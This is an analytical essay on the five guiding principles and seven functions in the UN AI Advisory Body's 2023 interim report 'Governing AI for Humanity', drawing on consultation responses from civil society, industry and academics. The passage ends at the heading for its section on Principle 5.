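# The Five Guiding Principles in the UN AI Advisory Body's 2023 Interim Report

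## What the Advisory Body was asked to do and what its principles apply to

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened 39 experts as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. He asked them to advise on the international governance of AI, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which states and others try to steer the technology across borders. The group published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December 2023. It sets out five guiding principles for new international institutions and seven functions for them to perform. A final report with the same title followed on 19 September 2024. The interim report's principles were a non-binding first attempt to say how states should build one or more world bodies for AI, if they build any.

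### Mandate and members

Guterres first proposed an AI advisory body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. When he launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, he warned that a handful of companies and countries held the expertise in AI and that this could turn "digital divides into chasms" (UN, 2023). He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, risks, and ways of using AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015 for 2030. The recommendations would then inform the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders due in September 2024, and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that states were negotiating for the summit.

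By the UN's count, the members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists people from government, companies, academia and civil society. The government members included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, and Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Artigas co-chaired the group with James Manyika of Google, and the company members also included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the academics, and Nighat Dad, who ran the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, was one of the civil society members. All of them served in a personal capacity and did not represent their employers or governments.

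In *Making AI work for everyone*, Hall and Hawes (2024) thought that two things set the group apart from other international efforts: it had members from Russia and China, and it was determined to give the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) a share in AI. Hall was describing her own committee, but the membership list supports the first point. It includes a Russian and two Chinese academics, whereas neither country belongs to the G7, which was running its own AI process that autumn.

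The terms of reference, which the UN AI Advisory Body printed as an annex, set two deadlines. A first report, due by 31 December 2023, had to give a high-level analysis of the options for international governance. A second, due by 31 August 2024, could make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. The Advisory Body delivered the first report ten days early and the second nineteen days late. In proposing an agency, members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures as well as "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". It is hard to design an agency with real powers over AI without infringing on any of those prerogatives, and the terms of reference do not specify which instruction takes priority.

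According to a note in the annexes, the interim report records a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point in it. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The text does not show who disagreed, or about what. This matters most for Principle 2, under which the Advisory Body asked for binding rules on companies. Senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were members, but their names in the annex are not evidence that they or their employers supported such rules.

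### The governance deficit

The UN AI Advisory Body made its case for UN involvement in four steps, spread over several chapters of the interim report.

The Advisory Body started from the observation that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states control the development of AI and collect most of the rewards (paragraph 12). This is because building AI takes data, computing power and skilled people, which only well-resourced states and large technology companies can get (paragraph 17). More than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, so the Advisory Body expected the gap to persist even if AI did only good, with the benefits going to "a club of the rich" (paragraph 3).

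AI systems are also used across borders, while most regulation is national. A system trained in one country can serve or harm people in many others, whose regulators have little power over the company that made it. The Advisory Body described governance as "territorial and fragmented" in paragraph 35 and expected friction between national rules as a result.

The third step concerns the guides and frameworks that already existed. There was "no shortage" of them (paragraph 39), and they used similar words, such as fairness and transparency. But states had not agreed on how to put those words into practice, and many communities in the Global South had taken no part in the discussions (paragraph 7). In many jurisdictions, governance could amount to companies policing themselves (paragraph 42).

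The Advisory Body concluded from these three premises that there was a "global governance deficit", and that the UN could help to fill it because every state belongs to it and has accepted its Charter. In places it made fairly modest claims for the UN, saying that the organisation "holds no panacea" (paragraph 8) and should not try to be the sole arbiter of AI governance (paragraph 73). It was bolder in paragraph 14, where it called the UN "uniquely positioned" to turn a patchwork of initiatives into a coherent whole.

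Figures for the claim that most countries were missing appear in the UN AI Advisory Body's later slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, not in the interim report. The Advisory Body counted which states had signed up to each of seven international AI initiatives, including the OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's 2023 safety summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none from the UN's group of Western European and other states.

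These striking numbers partly depend on which initiatives the Advisory Body counted. It left out regional initiatives, and the seven do not include UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which came from an organisation with nearly universal membership. Two of the seven came from the G7 and the G20, which are small by design. The count therefore shows that the forums in which rich countries discuss AI have limited membership, but not that 118 countries had no say on AI anywhere. That narrower finding is still enough for the third step of the argument, and scholars have largely accepted it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a paradox that frameworks multiply while few states take part in the important ones. The Advisory Body repeated the phrase "global governance deficit" in paragraph v of its final report.

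The last step is weaker. A forum that includes all states does fix the absence of most states, but it may not fix self-policing by companies, since universal membership gives the UN legitimacy but no particular leverage over the firms that build the most capable systems. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, raises a version of this objection to a recent book on AI governance. Showing that "we" need global governance, Chesterman argues, does not explain why the states and companies that hold power would create it. Chesterman was the Advisory Body's principal researcher when it drafted the final report.

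### The five principles

The UN AI Advisory Body set out the principles in paragraphs 46 to 56, under these headings:

1. "AI should be governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all" (paragraphs 46–47). People and countries that AI has so far passed by should share in its use and its governance.
2. "AI must be governed in the public interest" (paragraphs 48–50). Companies need outside rules as well as their own.
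3. "AI governance should be built in step with data governance" and, the heading continues, "the promotion of data commons" (paragraph 51). Data governance covers who may collect, hold and share data and on what terms; data commons are pools of data that many parties may use under agreed rules.
4. "AI governance must be universal, networked and rooted in adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration" (paragraphs 52–54). All states should accept the arrangements, and companies, researchers and civil society should have a place in them.
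5. "AI governance should be anchored in the UN Charter", in "International Human Rights Law" and in "other agreed international commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals" (paragraphs 55–56). New institutions should start from what states have already promised.

Principles 2 and 4 use "must", while Principles 1, 3 and 5 use "should". The Advisory Body did not explain the choice, which was most likely an accident of fast drafting by several people, as the group had less than two months from its launch to publication. In technical standards and much legal drafting, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a reader could take the public interest and universality to be the two principles that allow no exceptions. The Advisory Body's own usage counts against that reading. Under Principle 1, which uses "should", it wrote that all countries "must be able to participate"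 (paragraph 46). Under Principle 4, which uses "must", it wrote in the first sentence that governance efforts "should prioritize" universal buy-in (paragraph 52). The press release of the same day (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023) uses "should" for Principle 4 and "needs to be" for Principle 5, which reverses the relative strength of their headings.

### Principles for institutions, not for AI systems

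In paragraph 45 of the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body described its principles as a guide to "the formation of new global governance institutions for AI". They apply to the bodies that would make and oversee the rules, and offer engineers little guidance on how a system should behave. This distinguishes them from the many lists of AI principles that already existed by 2023.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, calls its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Like the Interim Report, it has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Most of the duties under them fall on "AI actors", those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, for example by deploying or operating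 it. These actors should give people enough information to challenge a system's output and keep records that let others trace how it reached a decision. UNESCO's member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It has ten similar principles, under which humans should make the final decision in matters of life and death, and nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

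If a hospital buys an AI tool for reading scans, the OECD's principles imply that a patient should be able to learn what the result is based on and contest it. Under UNESCO's, a life-and-death decision should stay with a person. The Advisory Body's five principles cover neither point. They apply to whoever writes the international standard for such tools, and concern whether the hospital's country was represented, whether the standard binds the manufacturer, and whether it is consistent with human rights law.

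The two kinds of text overlap somewhat. The OECD added five separate recommendations to governments, one of them on international cooperation. UNESCO's tenth principle, on "multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance", is close to the Advisory Body's Principle 4, and its recommendation also covers eleven areas of policy for states. The Advisory Body was slightly inconsistent about the scope of its principles. Paragraph 45 refers to "new global governance institutions", paragraph 78 to "any global AI governance framework", and paragraph 52, under Principle 4, to "any AI governance effort", which would include a national law or even a company's code of conduct. Paragraph 45 is the safest guide, because there the Advisory Body was explaining what the principles were for.

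### Seven functions, and a question to the public

The preliminary recommendations consisted of the principles and a list of seven institutional functions that international governance of AI should carry out at a minimum. The UN AI Advisory Body divided these functions into fifteen subfunctions and estimated how long each might take to set up. The table matches those estimates to the seven functions.

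| Function | Task | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies | 6–12 months |
| 2 | Make different countries' rules work together, under a global framework that the UN endorses | 6–24 months |
| 3 | Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk | 12–24 months |
| 4 | Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | 12–24 months |
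| 5 | Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models for the SDGs | 12–24 months |
| 6 | Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Over 36 months |
| 7 | Secure compliance and accountability on the basis of agreed norms | 24 to over 36 months |

The report lists the functions roughly in order from soft to hard governance. Function 1 needs an expert panel, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that reports about every six months. Function 7 might need treaties and a way to enforce them.

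The Advisory Body called its method "form follows function" (paragraph 79). It would first settle what an institution had to do and by what principles, before asking whether the right form was an agency, a network of existing bodies or something else. It examined eleven existing organisations, from the International Atomic Energy Agency to the International Labour Organization, and decided that none could serve as an exact model. The functions define an institution's work, and the principles limit how it may do that work. For instance, an expert panel would satisfy Function 1 whoever sat on it, but a panel from seven rich countries would fail Principles 1 and 4.

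That example is an inference from the two lists, because the Advisory Body did not show what each principle required of each function. Its discussion of the functions refers to a principle by number only once, in paragraph 62, where it cites Principle 4 for the idea that governance should rest on international norms. That idea is the subject of Principle 5, so the citation looks like a mistake. The Interim Report also has no rule for cases in which two principles conflict, such as when universal buy-in is possible only for norms too weak to serve the public interest.

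The text was open to revision. In Box 4, which lists questions for the next phase, the Advisory Body asked whether its principles properly reflected what a global regime for AI should aspire to, and asked a similar question about the functions. Anyone could respond through an online form until 31 March 2024. According to the UN's notice, which appears in eTrade for all's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the organisers would treat all submissions as public, and they apologised that they lacked the time and resources to offer the form in languages other than English. An English-only form was a poor fit for a consultation on inclusive governance. The secretariat also approached other international organisations directly, and the OECD (2024), whose own principles the Advisory Body had reviewed, published its input on the closing day.

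## Principles 1 and 4 on who takes part in governing AI

Principles 1 and 4 are easy to confuse because both call for more people and countries to take part in governing AI. Principle 1 is about who gets to take part, while Principle 4 is about getting everyone to accept the outcome and about the institutions that could achieve this. Many respondents to the consultation shared both aims but complained that the Advisory Body had not explained how to achieve them.

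### What Principle 1 demands

The UN AI Advisory Body made three separate demands in paragraphs 46 and 47. One is that people should be able to use AI and prosper from it. The Advisory Body wrote that many of the world's peoples could not yet use AI in a way that "meaningfully improves their lives", and that all citizens should be able to "achieve prosperity through AI". Paragraph 46 also covers taking part in the development of AI. In paragraph 19, the Advisory Body wrote that entrepreneurs in regions with little AI capacity "require and deserve the ability to create their own AI solutions".

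The Interim Report also calls for all countries, "big or small", to be able to take part in governing AI. This demand is independent of the one about people. Citizens may use foreign AI tools every day while their government belongs to no forum that writes rules for those tools. This was presumably true of many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's later count. A government can also have a seat and a vote while most of its people have no internet connection.

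The Advisory Body called for "affirmative and corrective steps" to help communities that have long had no real part in technology, such as "women and gender diverse actors". These steps include access and capacity building, the UN's term for training and other help that lets people or governments do a job themselves. The Advisory Body did not say who should pay for them.

### What Principle 4 adds

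In paragraph 52, the Advisory Body wrote that, "in addition to inclusive participation" (for which it referred back to Principle 1), any AI governance effort should prioritise "universal buy-in". Universal buy-in means that everyone accepts the rules, including those who did not help to make them. A conference of 193 states that ends in deadlock has participation without buy-in. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the eleven organisations that the Advisory Body reviewed, comes close to the opposite. Its roughly 40 members write standards against money laundering that more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow.

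In paragraph 53, the Advisory Body recommended that existing institutions review their work in light of AI, but thought this "not enough". It also wanted states to entrust new coordination and supervision functions to "a new organizational structure", with old and new institutions as nodes in a network. Under such a scheme, the World Health Organization might deal with medical AI and the International Labour Organization (ILO) with software that screens job applicants, while the new structure would look for contradictions between their rules and for uses of AI that neither covered. The Advisory Body's press release refers to new global institutions, but its summary of Principle 4 mentions only existing ones and a "networked approach".

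In paragraph 54, the Advisory Body called for "innovative structures" to engage companies, academics and civil society alongside governments. It offered two models, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the UN Global Compact. Each ILO member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes individually on treaties about working conditions. The Global Compact is a voluntary scheme in which companies promise to respect ten principles on matters such as human rights and corruption, and report on their progress. An AI company would help write the law under the first model and would make public promises under the second.

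### Access to AI and power over it

Groups from the Global South wanted more than access to AI. IT for Change, an Indian digital policy organisation, welcomed the interim report as an "important starting point" but asked for more emphasis on a rights-based approach. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, argued that access and capacity building alone could not overcome global inequality, and that Principle 1 also needed ways to hold companies to account. In *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance*, Research ICT Africa (2024) agreed with the report that AI's benefits are unequally shared, and asked for redress and redistribution.

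In paragraphs 46 and 47 of the interim report, Principle 1 includes corrective steps and a role for countries in governance as well as access to AI. In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body reduced the principle to the statement that all citizens "should be able to access and meaningfully use AI tools". That line omits both corrective steps and countries' role in governance, although the release mentions "an equitable voice for all countries" elsewhere.

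The interim report is less clear about how much rich states owe to poor ones. Under the UN's 1992 climate convention, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities": all share a duty to protect the climate, but rich states have to do more, because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to act. The Advisory Body used a similar phrase, "shared and differentiated responsibilities", in paragraph 58, but applied it to companies, governments and international organisations, not to rich and poor states. In paragraph 19 it expected countries to invest in their own talent, data and computing power, with international assistance as a supplement, so even a country with little money would have to invest first. It was more generous in paragraph 23, which raised the idea of shared access to these resources through a "distributed-CERN", named after the European physics laboratory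 that many states fund together, but it did not oblige any state to contribute.

The Advisory Body may have had political reasons to be vague here. Kaye (2024), a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that Western powers have historically resisted demands to redistribute resources, and that nothing suggested they had changed their minds.

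Two respondents doubted that Principle 1 was really about AI. The trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) wrote that developing countries need infrastructure and skills in any case, and that AI is one more reason to invest in them. She also thought it premature to state as fact that a few states and companies were getting most of the benefits, since early research had found that AI at work helps the least experienced workers most. Bryson, in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (written with Barbora Bromová), wanted paragraph 46 to be about "the full benefits of human technology and wealth", because nobody can solve these problems for AI alone. The Advisory Body partly conceded this in paragraph 18, which lists broadband and reliable electricity among the things countries need before they can take part. An AI institution that carried out Principle 1 in full would therefore do much of a development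 bank's work.

It is also unclear which communities count as excluded. Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, wrote on behalf of a British research network that vulnerable communities also exist outside the Global South, and that there are several digital divides. People may have an internet connection but lack the skill to use it, or use it in ways that don't benefit them. Paragraph 47 sets no geographical limit, so it can cover a poor district of a rich country. But when the Advisory Body restated Principle 1 in paragraph 52, it mentioned only "previously excluded communities in the Global South".

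### Whose agreement, and to what

Kaye asked whether universal buy-in meant the agreement of all states and all stakeholders, or of some majority. Paragraph 52 leaves this unclear because it refers to "universal buy-in by different member states and stakeholders", where "universal" suggests all of them and "different" suggests only a range of them. The answer matters most for companies. If their agreement is necessary, a large AI developer could hold up a rule meant to restrain it. The Advisory Body probably did not want that, since it asked for binding rules on companies under Principle 2. The most sensible reading is that states have to agree and others should be persuaded where possible, but the Interim Report does not say this.

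Kaye also asked why countries should harmonise their rules if the problem is that a few companies and states have too much power. Interoperability, meaning that different countries' AI rules can work together, is convenient for multinational companies, but a regulator with its own approach to data protection may see less reason to fit in with a country whose approach is very different. He suggested that a variety of rules might itself counter concentrated power, and was puzzled that the Advisory Body had not considered competition law.

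The interim report contains two partial replies. In paragraph 52, the UN AI Advisory Body wanted harmonisation to "avoid accountability gaps". If a company can move to a country with no rules and serve the rest of the world from there, people harmed by its system may have nobody to sue. In paragraph 66, the Body argued that developers in the Global South need common standards so that start-ups can test and sell their products across borders. Google can afford lawyers for fifty jurisdictions, but a small firm in Nairobi cannot.

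These replies justify common minimum rules, and perhaps common technical standards, but not identical laws. The Advisory Body seems to have accepted this in paragraph 40, where it mentioned the need for "different regulatory approaches to co-exist". But it never said how far harmonisation should go, which left room for the fear that harmonisation would override national law. Derechos Digitales warned of a "race to the bottom" and wanted the Advisory Body to delete all references to legal interoperability until their implications were clear. Bryson suspected that "oversized actors" wanted a worldwide jurisdiction like the one in which they had grown too powerful. Nordås said that people turn to the word "interoperability" whenever countries cannot agree, and called it "easier said than done".

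In paragraph 53, the Advisory Body claimed that the private sector increasingly favoured a coordinated and interoperable framework, and that civil society's worries about human rights pointed "in a similar direction". The responses only partly support the first claim. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, hoped that the UN would align states' approaches but also asked for flexibility to suit their differing contexts. The App Association (2024), in *AI Body Interim Report Feedback*, saw the UN as a forum where countries could share good practice while each tailored its own rules. Kaye thought the claim about civil society debatable, since such groups might prefer strong human rights protection to coordination, and the submission from Derechos Digitales supports his view.

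### Seats at the table

The heading of Principle 4 refers to "multi-stakeholder collaboration". Kaye considered this very different from multistakeholder governance and "perhaps less meaningful". In multistakeholder governance, engineers, companies and civil society groups help to run a system, as they do with the internet, whereas a company or charity can collaborate with an institution without having any say in its decisions. Kaye accepted that states would have the last word in a UN body, but wanted civil society groups and technical experts to be accredited participants who could even chair committees.

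Most of the wording supports his suspicion. The ILO is the only model in paragraph 54 that gives votes to anyone other than governments, and the UN AI Advisory Body cited it as a past effort "to engage the private sector", without mentioning that workers have as many votes there as employers. In paragraph 58, companies share "primary responsibility" for the seven functions with governments and international organisations, while civil society supplies evidence and holds others to account. The consultation questions in Box 4 include one about the best mechanism for industry participation but none about the best mechanism for civil society participation.

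This imbalance worried several respondents. Kiden and colleagues observed that industry already dominates consultations of this kind. AlgorithmWatch (2024), in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for "AI" hype*, agreed with Principle 1 but wanted it to address the unequal power of stakeholders by funding the weaker ones and limiting lobbying by the stronger. It also insisted that governments, not companies, should introduce governance measures. That is a narrower idea of participation than Kaye's, at least for companies. The two positions are compatible if civil society takes part in decisions and companies are only consulted, but the ILO would then be a poor model, because employers vote there.

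In its 2024 feedback on the interim report, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet access and rights, asked for "built-in mechanisms for participation" instead of an aspiration added on top. It also wanted public money to pay for women's access to AI infrastructure. Davies's *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, written for the campaign group Connected by Data, likewise called for institutional arrangements that could put Principle 1 into practice. The Advisory Body had deliberately left these arrangements open. It listed "inclusive participation" as a subfunction that would take 6 to 12 months to set up, and asked the public in Box 4 which structures would best uphold the principles.

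Derechos Digitales suggested that meetings always allow people to take part online on equal terms, and that civil society choose its representatives through existing procedures, such as those of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. Partnership on AI (2024), in *PAI's Response to the UN's Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report*, offered a forthcoming framework to help developers consult the people whom their tools affect. This is worthwhile, but it concerns the design of AI systems, and consulting a community about a product doesn't give it a part in writing the rules for the company.

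APC accepted that a new, dedicated UN organ could be useful but also feared more bureaucracy and tight budgets. Existing bodies often fall short because governments do not fund or support them, and another layer would spread the same money more thinly. Nordås wanted the Advisory Body to go through the new problems AI raises one by one, check which ones existing institutions could handle, and create new institutions only for the rest. Bryson would have deleted the sentence "But this is not enough."

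This objection exposes a gap in the argument, because an existing organisation might still be able to take on the coordination even if none can serve as an exact model. Paragraph 53 is also hard to reconcile with the promise in paragraph 79 not to propose any single model yet, because a new structure, even a small office, is already part of a model.

### A small club of leading states

Suppose four states, home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems, negotiate for six months without inviting anyone else and agree on strict safety rules. Under these rules, no company on their territory may release a new system until an independent laboratory has tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

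Under Principle 1, institutions should govern AI "by and for the benefit of all". The club comes closer to governing for everyone's benefit than to governing by everyone, because people everywhere gain from the tests but the other 189 UN members had no part in designing them. How serious this is depends on whom the rules bind. If they bind only the four states' own companies, outsiders lose little beyond some delay in getting new systems. If the four also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that have not signed, they are deciding how other countries may develop, and the result looks much like the "club of the rich" in paragraph 3. Derechos Digitales proposed a stricter standard, under which every country would have "voice and vote" in any decision on AI with global impact. The club would fail that standard even if its rules bound only its members' own companies.

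The implications of Principle 4 depend on the word "prioritize" in paragraph 52, which could mean that universal agreement has to come first in time. The club would then have to wait, possibly for years. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated that negotiating norms would take 24 to 36 months and setting up enforcement more than 36, and Kiden and colleagues doubted that universal buy-in would ever come. In the meantime, companies could release untested systems. The Advisory Body wrote in paragraph 31 that scientific uncertainty "should not lead to governance paralysis", but added in the next sentence that acting on a consensus requires global cooperation. Biological weapons are an especially awkward case because delay could do the most harm in international security, the same field in which the Advisory Body claimed "unique legitimacy" for the UN (paragraph 73).

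"Prioritize" could also mean that universal agreement is the most important aim, and that the club may work towards it in stages. Paragraph 64 supports this reading, because there the Advisory Body suggested linking national AI safety institutes. These are government bodies that test advanced systems, and only a few rich countries had founded or announced one by then. The club could likewise be one node in the network described in paragraph 53. On this reading, the greater danger is a second club with different rules, since the Advisory Body wanted to avoid "competing frameworks".

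Bryson proposed to remove the difficulty by deleting "universal" from the heading of Principle 4 and asking for "the widest possible" buy-in in paragraph 52. She also wanted to add that nobody should have a veto, and that states should attract others with rewards, such as access to digital products. The Advisory Body had not given anyone a veto, but UN negotiations often proceed by consensus, so she had reason to worry that one reluctant state could block an agreement. A drawback of "the widest possible" is that the four states could claim that no more could have joined in six months.

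The founders would have a better defence if they let any state join on equal terms, helped new members pay for laboratories, and reopened the rules after two years with a vote for every member. That would largely satisfy Principle 4 on the second reading. It would satisfy Principle 1 only belatedly, because newcomers would have spent up to two years under rules they had not helped write, and would have to negotiate changes to a text that already suited the founders.

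## Principles 2, 3 and 5 on the public interest, data and international law

Principles 2, 3 and 5 concern the content of AI governance rules, which could be bad even if every state joined the body that wrote them. They cover whose interests governance should serve, how it should treat the data that AI systems learn from, and which existing law it must respect.

### What Principle 2 asks for

In paragraph 49, the UN AI Advisory Body called the common standard of "do no harm" necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that accountability "cannot rely on self-regulation alone". For example, a firm that sells an accurate crop disease app only in rich countries harms nobody, but farmers elsewhere get nothing from it. A company that writes its own rules can also drop them when they become expensive to follow. The Advisory Body gave social media as its example of how quickly a product can spread across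 borders.

Paragraph 49 of the Interim Report asked for "binding norms enforced by member states consistently". States would do the enforcing and the paragraph does not mention a UN regulator, which makes the proposal less radical than it may sound. The Advisory Body was more cautious about global rules under Function 7. It said it "cannot rule out" that the world would need legally binding norms and enforcement, and it thought that non-binding norms might be enough in some cases (paragraph 73). The two passages are compatible if paragraph 49 is about national law and paragraph 73 is about treaties. But "consistently" could mean either that every state should enforce much the same rules, which would be hard to achieve without a treaty, or only that each state should apply its own rules evenly to all companies.

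The Advisory Body never defined the public interest. In paragraph 50 it listed policy goals that governance efforts must "bear in mind": diversity, equity, inclusion, sustainability, well-being, competitive markets and healthy innovation ecosystems. Governance efforts must also take account of "missed uses", its term for benefits people lose because of too much caution. Governing in the public interest also implies spending on public technology and on officials' skills.

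These goals can conflict. If a government requires a licence for every medical AI tool, patients may be safer, but small firms that can't afford the paperwork may leave the market. Paragraph 50 doesn't rank the goals, so the government could defend either requiring the licence or not requiring it as in the public interest. The only policies the principle clearly excludes are those that put private interests first, and few governments would describe their own policies that way.

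DTH-Lab, a digital health research group, wanted to replace "public interest" with "public value". It considered the public interest binary, since a use of AI either serves it or doesn't. To assess public value, a regulator would weigh a use's risks against its public benefits, and ask who benefits, how long the benefits will last and how to correct any harm. This is more informative than a list of goals. However, AlgorithmWatch objected to this kind of weighing, at least where human rights are at stake, arguing that potential benefits such as efficiency gains cannot simply outweigh infringements of rights. A regulator could accept both views by treating rights as limits and comparing public value only among the options that respect them, but Principle 2 alone does not set those limits.

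### Binding rules and concentrated markets

*Responsible AI Governance*, a paper from a British research network, agreed that states should supplement "non-binding nudges" with legally binding norms. It argued that companies and public bodies tend to choose low-cost options with little accountability when they regulate themselves. Its example was the UK's Post Office scandal, in which courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices because faulty accounting software, Horizon, had shown money missing. Horizon was not AI, but the example fits the argument quite well because the Post Office vouched for its own system and brought most of the prosecutions itself. The paper also wanted states to develop binding norms at home before attempting them at the UN, because a right is of little use without a court that can provide a remedy.

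The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) disagreed about timing. Its press statement asked for "flexible approaches", and its *Submission to the United Nations Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence’s Interim Report* (2024) recommends starting with high-level principles and voluntary commitments. Governments should keep binding obligations for "tangible harms and well-established risks", not for what the technology might do in future. CCIA argued that rules written early can slow innovation and soon become outdated. It also asked the Advisory Body to delete Function 7, on the grounds that enforcement is a job for governments and not for the UN.

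On that last point, CCIA and paragraph 49 agree in leaving enforcement to states. They differ on how much evidence a government needs before it legislates, for which paragraph 49 sets no threshold. A government that legislates on a guess may regulate the wrong thing, but if it waits until harm is well established, a product may already have hundreds of millions of users and an industry that depends on it, which is presumably why the Advisory Body brought up social media. Two years later, CCIA (2026) still preferred "market-driven international standards and high-level principles" in its advice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum.

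AlgorithmWatch thought the interim report too timid. By its count, six of the seven functions dealt only with observation, soft law and self-regulation. It accepted that a global treaty on AI was not feasible while conflicts between countries were increasing. But it said the Advisory Body could study existing binding laws and write guidelines on how other countries might copy them, which would be a practical way to make national rules more consistent.

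Derechos Digitales agreed that binding national norms were critical, but pointed out that countries also differ in their capacity to regulate and oversee companies. A country whose ministry has only two lawyers may pass the same law as the EU but be unable to enforce it. The Advisory Body's call for investment in public officials partly addresses this objection, though paragraph 50 does not identify who would fund it.

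Another objection is that the Advisory Body noted market concentration without proposing a way to reduce it. In paragraph 48 it repeated its point about concentration, then moved on to the other people who deploy and use AI. AlgorithmWatch, in a comment on Principle 1 that applies at least as well here, wanted it to address market concentration "as opposed to just noting it descriptively". The Advisory Body did include "competitive markets" among the goals in paragraph 50, but it named no means of achieving them, such as blocking mergers or making dominant firms share computing power. APC likewise asked it to identify specific measures against concentrated knowledge and power, and Derechos Digitales suggested looking at taxation and competition law. A binding safety rule would not replace such measures, and could even help the largest companies if only they could afford to comply.

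### Principle 3: protecting data and using it

In Principle 3, which consists only of paragraph 51, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that nobody can govern AI in the public interest without also governing data, because many major AI systems depend on it. It called for laws and "techno-legal arrangements" that protect the privacy and security of personal data "while actively facilitating the use of such data". One such arrangement might be a contract combined with software that lets researchers run calculations on a hospital's records without copying them.

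"Such data" refers back to personal data, so the Advisory Body wanted both more protection and more use of the same information. These aims are sometimes compatible, as in the hospital example. When they conflict, paragraph 51 requires only that the arrangements be "consistent with applicable laws" and "consistent with local or regional law". People's protection would therefore depend on their country's privacy law, and paragraph 51 would not restrict a country that had none.

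Kaye noted that the Advisory Body recognised the clash between privacy and access "without providing a formula to resolve it". If an authority has to choose between keeping data private and using it in an AI system, he asked, should human rights or the drive towards innovation take priority, and who decides? The Advisory Body seems to have known that the matter was open, since it asked in Box 4 how to promote the "privacy-preserving sharing of datasets" between countries.

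The last sentence of paragraph 51 encourages "public data commons", especially for data that helps with problems such as climate change, public health and crisis response. "Public data" could mean data open to everyone or data that public bodies hold. The difference matters much more for tax returns and medical files, which governments hold but don't publish, than for rainfall records, which are both.

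CCIA welcomed this part of the principle. It wanted governments to open their statistics on disease, harvests and schooling to AI developers, and it asked the Advisory Body to list data localisation (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country) among the barriers to AI. Derechos Digitales thought that mixing data protection with data commons "risks emptying the principle completely". It wanted the Advisory Body to concentrate on protection and to endorse standards such as minimisation (collecting no more data than needed) and purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which it was collected). Any data commons would have to meet the same standards. Purpose limitation is a serious obstacle for AI because developers often want data collected years earlier for another reason.

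IT for Change sent a submission to the Advisory Body's consultation on AI and data, held on 13 May 2024. In the submission, *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body’s Report*, Gurumurthy and Ashraf were worried that a data commons would lead to free-riding and "intellectual monopolies". They asked for different sharing rules for different kinds of data, controls on who may use the global pool, and measures against the misuse of intellectual property. If everyone may use a shared pool on equal terms, the company with the most computing power will probably gain the most. It could train a model on data from Kenyan or Indian clinics, protect the model as its own property and sell it to those clinics. Gurumurthy and Ashraf therefore wanted the communities that the data came from to keep sovereignty over it and receive a fair share of the benefits. The Advisory Body mentioned neither condition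 in paragraph 51.

*Responsible AI Governance* suggests seven alternatives to a commons, which the network took from a 2020 study by van Geuns and Brandusescu. They differ mostly in who controls the data. In a data cooperative, people pool their data and manage it together. A data trust puts stewards in charge, and a data fiduciary is an intermediary between individuals and those who collect data about them. Indigenous data sovereignty transfers control from governments and institutions to Indigenous peoples. The others are marketplaces where people sell their data, intermediation that limits how much data a collector takes and for what purpose, and "data altruism", in which people donate data for non-commercial use. Several of these would partly address IT for Change's concerns, because someone other than the developer sets the terms. They could also coexist with a commons, which might suit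 weather data better than medical data.

None of these arrangements settles what happens when data crosses a border. Nordås noted that the World Trade Organization was probably the best place for global rules on data flows but had made no progress. Its e-commerce negotiators had recently dropped the subject, along with a ban on data localisation and protection for source code. Singapore had helped to pioneer agreements among smaller groups of countries, which had gone further. The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a global AI data framework in its final report.

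### Principle 5 and the legal force of its anchors

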